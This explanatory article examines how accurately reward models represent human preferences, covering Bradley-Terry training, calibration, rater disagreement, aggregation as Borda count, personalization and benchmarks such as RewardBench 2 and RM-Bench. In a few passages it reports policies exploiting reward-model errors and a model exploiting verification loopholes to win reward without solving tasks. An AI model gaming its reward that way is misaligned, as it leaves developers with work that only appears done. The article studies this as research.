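# Can a reward model represent human preferences accurately in every domain?

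## What does a reward model represent, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model is a learned model that gives an AI system's output a score meant to track how much people would prefer it. Developers train language models on these scores when they want qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or a clear explanation. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), an early statement of the idea from the AI company DeepMind, divides the task into learning from a user's feedback what the user wants and then training a system to achieve it. The system being trained is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

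Leike and colleagues based the plan on two assumptions. The first is that for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. The second is that a model can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". That phrase doesn't specify a number, and choosing one takes some care because "accuracy" can refer to several quantities that do not always increase together.

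### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds an output that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, and trains the network to give the higher number to the response the annotator picked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts the usual sizes between 350 million and 70 billion parameters, with larger models generally performing better on new material.

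The link between numbers and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer A is the logistic function σ of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded picks become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this sum over all the comparisons:

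loss = − Σ log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. In the table below, the gap is the score of the response people chose minus the score of the one they rejected.

| Score gap | Probability the model gives to the human choice | Loss on the pair | Weight in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
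| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The weight is 1 − σ(gap), so the fitting depends mostly on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally, and very little on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

A gap of 2 between the scores of two responses means that the higher-scored one is preferred in about 88 of 100 comparisons, not that it is much better. If every annotator slightly prefers response A, the data push the gap towards infinity. If half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the gap is zero, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart. Whether one score can represent people who disagree is a separate problem.

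Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Suppose one model scores two answers at 4 and 3, and another scores them at −96 and −97. Both predict a 73% preference for the first answer, so comparison data on that prompt can't distinguish the models. Adding a constant c(x) to every score on prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change the likelihood of the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the general theory of when such scores can be recovered to a 1957 paper by Ford. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that two reward model scores are meaningfully comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the items. A network trained only to compare poems with poems and proofs with proofs can still score a poem 5 and a proof 3, but its training data doesn't determine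 which should score higher. A rule such as "withhold any answer that scores below 2" has the same weakness, because the added constant can move an answer across the threshold.

Some preferences do not fit the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including ties, conflicting qualities (a safe but unhelpful answer still gets a single score), and circular preferences. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, each comparison requires a score gap of about 0.85, but the gaps around the circle must add up to zero. The best-fitting scores are therefore all equal, and the model predicts an even split on all three comparisons, despite a clear majority in each.

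### What developers do with the scores

One use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before optimization. The quantity to maximize is then

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference), where KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

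with p(y) the policy's probability for response y, q(y) the reference policy's, and β the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two agree. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37.

KL divergence measures only how far a policy is from the reference policy, and a small divergence can still make a bizarre answer far more likely. If the reference policy produces a certain bizarre answer once in a billion tries, and a new policy produces it once in a hundred while keeping all other answers in the same proportions, the divergence is about 0.15. That is less than half the divergence for the shift between two ordinary answers.

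The other main use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but that a larger n makes it easier to find a response that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

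The undetermined constant c(x) does not affect which response best-of-n selects, because best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. It also does not affect which policy ranks highest in reinforcement learning, because it adds the same amount to every policy's average reward.

### Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

The network described so far, with its single numerical output, is a scalar reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips that network and trains the policy straight on the comparisons, yet a reward model is hidden inside the result. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective above gives each response a probability proportional to q(y) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

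r(x, y) = β log( p(y) / q(y) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

and the Bradley-Terry formula cancels that last term. Anyone holding a DPO-trained policy and its reference can therefore read off an implicit reward.

A generative reward model is a language model that scores or ranks responses by writing out a judgment. It typically writes a critique and then a verdict, and training compares the verdict with the human label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a weakness, because a correct verdict can follow an unsound critique.

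The type of reward model measurably affects accuracy. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which four responses to a task differ in style and each prompt fits exactly one of them. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery fits a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop fits a chatty one. A scalar reward model from the Tulu 3 family picked the fitting response in 62.68% of pairs, compared with 55.38% for the implicit reward of a DPO policy with the same backbone. A generative model's accuracy depends heavily on how its judgment is extracted, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored anywhere from 43.77% to 66.81%. The low figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because a judge that scores responses one at a time often gives equal scores, and the benchmark counts a tie as a miss.

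### Four measures of fidelity

The figure in those comparisons is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing yields 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a narrow misranking counts the same as a large one.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A reward model's confidence in a pair is the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, compute by sorting pairs into ten bins by confidence:

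ECE = Σ over bins (share of pairs in the bin) × | average confidence − accuracy |

If a reward model is 90% confident on 600 pairs and right on 80% of them, and 60% confident on another 400 and right on 60%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06, and its pairwise accuracy is 72%. Multiplying all its scores by ten leaves the rankings and the accuracy unchanged, but a gap of 1, which meant 73% confidence, becomes a gap of 10, which means 99.995%. Best-of-n still picks the same responses, but reinforcement learning gives a different result because the KL penalty is ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

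More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found this correlation among models from a public leaderboard, but it was loose enough that a model could be strong on one measure and weak on the other. Calibration can even improve as accuracy falls. When LeVine and colleagues translated English prompts into other languages and left the responses in English, the accuracy of the reward model they tested fell from 72.3% to about 70.3%, while its ECE improved from 14.5% to 10.8%.

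Best-of-n accuracy is the share of cases in which a reward model scores the preferred response above all its rivals. With four candidates, guessing yields 25%. Among 24 reward models on Zhou and Li's benchmark, the top pairwise accuracy was 69.97% and the top best-of-n accuracy was 49.27%. If errors were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would score the preferred response above three rivals only 34% of the time, so the errors evidently cluster in the hard cases.

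The last measure, and the one that ultimately matters, is the true reward of the policy after optimization. The true reward is the score that would express what people want, but nobody observes it directly. The algorithm optimizes a proxy reward, here the reward model's output. Experimenters therefore use a large reward model, called a gold reward model, to stand in for the true reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* used this method in 2026 to compare several designs and found a difference that the other measures would not have shown. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model and two alternatives did about equally well under best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning, performance with the two alternatives soon declined as the policy learned to exploit them.

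*RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark of this kind, shows the same divide on a larger scale. Its accuracy scores strongly predicted how well reward models did in best-of-n sampling, but results after RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) weighted each ranking error by its expected harm during training. The weighted scores usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. A wrong score has almost no effect if the policy almost never produces that response, so the harm depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and a fixed set of test pairs contains no information about the policy.

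### Prompt shift and response shift

Each of these figures describes a reward model's performance on a particular set of prompts and responses. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For reward models, prompt shift means unfamiliar requests, such as medical questions given to a model trained on casual chat. Response shift means unfamiliar answers, which can happen even on familiar prompts. LeVine and colleagues separated the two by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish or German.

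Users cause most prompt shift. Developers cause part of the response shift, because reinforcement learning is meant to change what the policy writes, and the annotators compared responses from an earlier policy. A sound measurement would therefore test the reward model on the policy's responses as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this over 25,600 responses written during training, and found an ECE of 0.074 for its own reward, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge on the same network. But the experiment had an answer key, which doesn't exist for most of what people ask a reward model to judge.

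### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

Developers now tend to use an answer key or a test suite where one exists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows written rubrics, and the same network writes and judges the responses. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA kept a separate RLHF stage after the stages with verifiable rewards, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines the two kinds of training and routes each sample to a verifier or a reward model. For example, a verifier gives a C++ program a reward of 1 if it gets full credit on the problem's tests and 0 otherwise.

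*GLM-5* (2026) describes combining three kinds of reward because each has a weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned models that score outcomes train efficiently but are easier to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. The developers use these rewards for writing, translation, role-play and question answering, which have no test suites.

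Some rewards called "verifiable" still depend on a model's judgment. NVIDIA's mathematics and science rewards use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that model-based verifiers for science and mathematics beat a rule-based checker by 2.0% on average.

Automatic checks are also proxies. Shang and colleagues observe that mathematical checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) warns that a model can exploit loopholes in the verification and collect high rewards without solving the task. Checks can also reject acceptable behavior. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains software agents to obey written rules in travel, banking and office tasks, found that its rules blocked some legitimate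 actions. Of 71 training runs that had completed the task but counted as violations, 26 were false alarms, because the rules, applied exactly as written, did not match what their author meant.

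## Is there a single set of human preferences to represent?

Pairwise accuracy assumes that there is a single human choice for the reward model to match. Many comparisons do have one. For example, if one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, almost everyone picks the first. Other comparisons face four problems that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve: people disagree with each other, one person's preferences can be unstable or incomplete, raters can't always judge what they are comparing, and a choice alone doesn't show whether someone got what they wanted or made a mistake.

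### How often raters agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response, the figure was 24%.

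Most of these disputes came from taste or vague requests, not carelessness. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Factual errors and garbled output contributed to 14% and 24% of disputes.

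Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. *TaP* (2025) used 300 prompts with two responses each and allowed ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared a company's trained annotators with an outside group on 209 items, including general knowledge and mathematics. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a response broke a specific written rule.

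The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What raters judged | Source | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 0.12 (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure) |
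| Which response is better (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.27 |
| How helpful each response is (HelpSteer2) | Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.39 |
| Which response is better, two rater groups | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 70% | – |
| Which response is better, 300 prompts | *TaP* | nearly 80% | – |
| Whether a response breaks a written rule | *EUDAIMONIA* | 89% | 0.76 |

The 70% figure makes the disagreement between the two groups look worse than it is. They gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of items, and in the other mismatches one group rated the item a tie. The 89% figure comes from only 90 comparisons.

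Disagreement limits the accuracy of any reward model that doesn't know who is asking. The best such a model can do is predict the majority choice on each pair. Suppose two random raters agree on 75% of pairs. If every pair splits about 85 to 15, the best model matches a random rater 85% of the time. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, it matches only 75% of the time. The ceiling always lies between those two figures. For the persuasion task, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 56% and 67%. Benchmark accuracy can be higher if the benchmark's makers drop disputed pairs or score against the majority vote, but it is then a poor measure of how well the model predicts individuals' choices on disputed questions.

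Ordinary training also hides disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on majority votes from MultiPref, and its predictions for disputed pairs resembled those for pairs where raters agreed. It gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.79 when raters agreed, and still gave one response 0.66 when most raters had called a tie. Training on every individual vote made the model less confident overall, but it still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

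### What one score does with a mixed population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons from people who disagree ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any output any score.

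The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. For each output a, the wins that the scores predict must add up to the wins in the data:

Σ over b of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is larger for an output with a higher score, so the output with the higher score must also have more wins.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

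| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted scores rank B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. B scores about 0.31 above A, which corresponds to a prediction that only 42% prefer A. If the developer removes C, A ranks above B and the predicted share preferring A rises to 60%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A also ranks above B if the developer samples the A–B pair more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer compares and how often, and a larger dataset with the same mix of comparisons only estimates the same scores more precisely.

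It is debatable whether B is the wrong answer, since 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But A beats every rival head-to-head, which makes it a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to pick such winners among the known defects of Borda count. People can also gain by lying about their preferences under this rule. If A's supporters pretend to rank B last, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

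Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units, the average user gains 3.2 units, yet responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always rank outputs by average benefit from comparisons alone, though it is possible in special cases, such as when individual differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every output.

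### One person, several answers

A developer could avoid voting by modeling one person, but that person may not have a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioral research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. In other studies, people chose A over B and then rated B higher, or chose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

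Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback on AI. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the label depends heavily on which raters the developer counts. The filtered label isn't necessarily correct, because inconsistent raters may also hold different views from everyone else.

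Some variation in people's answers is harmless. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can usefully learn. Variation is a problem when the answer depends on the wording or the order of the options, or when the person has no view at all. Consistency checks don't detect when one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Clearer instructions would help with this, but collecting more ratings under the old instructions wouldn't.

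Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues emphasize in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences can also be incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a blunt, honest eulogy against a kind, evasive one, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, fixing a typo in one would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose after the fix, no pair of scores represents her view, because any two scores either rank one eulogy higher or rate them as equal.

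### When raters agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't guarantee that raters are right. If five raters all miss the same bug in a program, they agree perfectly, and the reward model learns to score the faulty program highly. Such cases challenge Leike and colleagues' assumption that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. More raters can average out individual mistakes but not a blind spot they share, so fixing the problem requires better-equipped raters.

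Experts also disagree on some questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies from language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on endorsement, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

AI raters are more consistent than human raters. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, well above the human rate. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, because models trained on similar text may share errors. How well AI raters match people depends on which people they are compared with. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, a pipeline built mainly on GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators on 64% of items and with the outside group on 44%.

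### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose a rater picks a flattering answer that contains a false claim. The recorded choice doesn't show whether she values flattery above accuracy or wanted accuracy and missed the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behavior and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). At least three odd explanations fit any behavior perfectly:

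- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward.
- She wants exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she gets every decision wrong.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the argument already gives the observer complete knowledge of her behavior.

Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation, and they argue that preferring the shortest program makes the problem worse. A short program can build each of the odd explanations from the behavior, while a realistic account of human biases takes a longer one. Even if the observer starts with the realistic account, reversing both the reward and the planner produces the same behavior and adds almost nothing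 to the program's length. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

Inferring preferences from people's choices requires assumptions about people that the choices can't supply. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that raters make random mistakes, and fewer of them as the gap in quality grows. If raters systematically fall for confident falsehoods, a model built on that assumption treats the error as a preference. Better assumptions are available, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. A developer who discards choices that raters made because they misread a fact is assuming that people want true answers, which is sensible but doesn't come from the choices themselves.

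### Scores conditioned on the user

When people disagree, one option is to give the reward model information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a rubric based on that user's stated needs. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid satisfying it. Human raters scored both kinds highly for general quality, with averages of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for the first and 4.3 to 4.7 for the second. On the personal rubric, the first averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

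No model passed 76% in any of the three domains. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72.4% to 75.9%, while GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%. But in these runs the researchers withheld the user's profile, so the models had no information about what the individual wanted. The scores mostly measure how often personal preferences match common ones. When Gemini 3 Flash received the rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so Gemini, at least, could apply information about the user once it had it.

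Even the 76% may be a little too high. The rejected responses were slightly worse in general quality, and simple classifiers using only style reached up to 65%. Gemini was also judging responses it had written.

In practice a reward model would have to work out a user's criteria from past behavior, which is harder. Including as many as ten of the user's past questions directly in the input lowered accuracy. Using a separate model to first turn this history into a guessed rubric restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model with and without profiles. On an 8-billion-parameter network, profiles improved 12 of 15 results, by at most 7.4 points, but on a 3-billion-parameter network the effect was mixed. Even a score that fits one user perfectly reproduces that user's mistakes.

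### Distributions and voting rules

A reward model that can't identify the user can still represent differences among users. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each response a distribution of scores. In one version, each distribution has a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

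They tested this on a dataset in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the model had no information about which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The distributional models did worse when judged by their average scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. They did better only when each response was judged by the low end of its score distribution, which cut the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the standard model's. Zhang and colleagues later found that distributional models were also better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on.

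A distribution can show that people disagree, but the developer still has to decide how to settle the disagreement. Judging options by the low end of the distribution favors whoever would be most unhappy. Another approach is to model groups of users separately and then apply an explicit voting rule. In the example with A, B and C, majority rule picks A, while a rule that protects the worst-off group picks B, because 40% rank A last. Every rule has problems. For instance, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that no option beats all the others. But people can see and debate an explicit rule, whereas ordinary training applies Borda count implicitly. To use this approach, the developer needs to know which votes came from which group, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label doesn't include that.

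### A claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. A system is representative if its estimate of a policy's average value to the population is within ε of the truth. It is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is robust if the policy keeps an acceptable average value with probability at least 1 − δ when conditions shift or someone attacks it. For a global population, with ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, they say the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of context dimensions.

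Sahoo and colleagues describe this as proven, but their paper supports it with an informal statement and sketches, and the conclusion doesn't follow from their definitions. They define representativeness only in terms of an average. If each person can report a policy's value on a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows that about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number is the same for a city or the whole world. Estimating a million policies at once takes about 88,000 people, far fewer than the 10 million to 100 million samples that Sahoo and colleagues say are required.

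The argument has other gaps. Its definition of robustness allows rare failures, but its case for intractability requires protection against the worst case. The lower bound on the resources required has n, apparently the population size, in the denominator, so the bound falls as the population grows. The definition of representativeness also doesn't capture the concern behind it, because a policy worth 0.5 to everyone has the same average as one worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the rest.

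Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources required and that they haven't tested the claim empirically. They argue more persuasively that, in practice, developers who recruit similar raters and give more weight to those who agree with each other get cleaner data by losing minority views.

### The argument against fixed specifications

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward model or a list of principles, is enough by itself to keep increasingly capable AI aligned. The argument has three premises. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, as David Hume argued. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single ranking captures them. And AI changes the world in ways that alter what value words mean. "Consent",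 for example, might mean explicit approval when developers train a system, but approval means less once users have formed an emotional bond with it.

Spizzirri adds that the usual fixes undermine one another. A system could keep separate scores for separate values, but it must still choose one action, and data about people's choices can't justify the weights it uses.

The premises support less than the full conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann also start from Hume's gap, but conclude that developers must add normative assumptions, not that a learned reward is hopeless. Berlin's view is contested, and even if he is right, an incomplete ranking can still order many pairs, such as a correct diagnosis above a wrong one. The third premise is a serious problem for a reward model that nobody updates. How serious it is depends on whether meanings drift faster than developers retrain the model, which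 is an empirical question.

Spizzirri replies that retraining only replaces one snapshot with another, and that a system's values should instead develop through continuing interaction with people. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under external monitoring, and doesn't claim to prove that every fixed approach must fail. The argument is a good reason to keep revising reward models, but it doesn't rule out one that is accurate enough for a particular task.

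### Norms for a role in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should be aligned with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of with human preferences. They argue that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a tutor who does a student's homework may satisfy the student's preferences and still be a bad tutor. Two parents with different tastes in tutors could agree on that without inferring it from the student's choices.

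A reward model could still do the scoring, but it would learn whether a response meets a standard instead of which response people like. The high agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* fits this idea, since its raters applied written rules. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and people can agree that a response breaks a rule while disagreeing about the rule. Raters can also miss violations. Spizzirri also objects that standards conflict, so a system meant to be both helpful and harmless still needs a way to prioritize them in each case.

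Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

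## How accurate are current reward models in different domains?

Benchmarks avoid disagreement by fixing the right answer in advance. Methods range from running a program's unit tests to asking another language model, so a score depends on the source of the answers as well as the quality of the reward model. On recent tests, the best reward models almost always recognize an off-topic answer and usually recognize a factual or calculation error. They are much worse at checking whether an answer follows exact instructions and at matching a style to a request, and their accuracy in judging robots varies enormously from one robot to another.

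### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The original *RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety, and pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. It has 2,985 prompts, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Its makers took many of the comparisons from existing datasets and checked the labels by hand. Some coding items pair a correct program with a buggy one. The test is now too easy for strong models, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model can score 93.9%. Developers also have to keep the test's prompts out of their training data. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from one of its training sets because they overlapped with those prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

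Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has four responses per prompt in most domains, and only one is right, so guessing yields 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. The table gives the best result in each domain among the 21 models with the highest average scores, all from 2025 or earlier.

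| Domain | Prompts | Source of the correct answer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models judge each response and must agree | 87.2% |
| Precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u" | 160 | A program checks the constraint, and people check each item | 66.3% |
| Mathematics and some science | 183 | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 89.8% |
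| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, and people check each item | 96.9% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | The makers alter the prompt to produce off-topic responses | 98.4% |
| Ties (several right answers) | 102 | Hand-made questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow | 90.6% |

The score for ties reflects both whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one and whether it gives the right answers similar scores.

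The factual accuracy figure is less reliable than the mathematics figure. People only spot-checked the labels, and a false claim that both judges accepted would count as true. Dropping responses the judges disagreed about probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Five different models hold the six top scores, partly because training that helps in one domain may not help in another. In training runs for *RewardBench 2*, Skywork's preference data helped most with focus and safety, while Tulu's data was better for factual accuracy. In mathematics, the underlying language model mattered most, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

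Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, found a similar conflict in how generative reward models reason. Training a model to weigh many criteria side by side raised its accuracy on preference questions by 1.1 points compared with ordinary critiques, but lowered it by 2.0 points on questions with a correct answer. Training it to solve the problem before judging lowered preference accuracy by 2.3 points and raised correctness accuracy by 0.6. However, after further reinforcement learning, a model trained on both kinds of reasoning outperformed models trained on only one, scoring 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness.

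Progress on *RewardBench 2* since 2025 looks modest in the published tables. The best average in the original results was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported 85.0% for a system built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 82.9% for the same system on a model more than four times as large.

### When the wrong answer looks better

RM-Bench uses 1,327 prompts to test whether a reward model can tell substance from presentation (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). Unit tests and known solutions determine which responses are correct for the 228 coding and 529 mathematics prompts. For the 129 chat prompts, the benchmark's creators made the wrong response by inserting factual errors into one from GPT-4o. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal, and 157 that only sound alarming, such as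 how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is a real answer.

Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The right response is more elaborate than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, matches its style in Normal ones, and is less elaborate in Hard ones. A model that always picked the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

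| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 72.2% | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on Skywork's 40-million-pair set | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

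The first two models do worse than chance when the wrong answer is better presented. The bias starts in the training data, where people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across several open datasets. Training then amplifies the bias. The later Skywork models show that far more data and more careful selection can remove most of it, at least on this test.

The RMB benchmark covers 49 real-world scenarios. Its answers come from the judgments of people or language models, so a score measures agreement with those judges. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) reported RMB results for two small generative reward models. The better one scored 84.7% on code and 73.9% on safety when comparing pairs of responses, and 74.6% on code and 56.0% on safety when picking the best of several.

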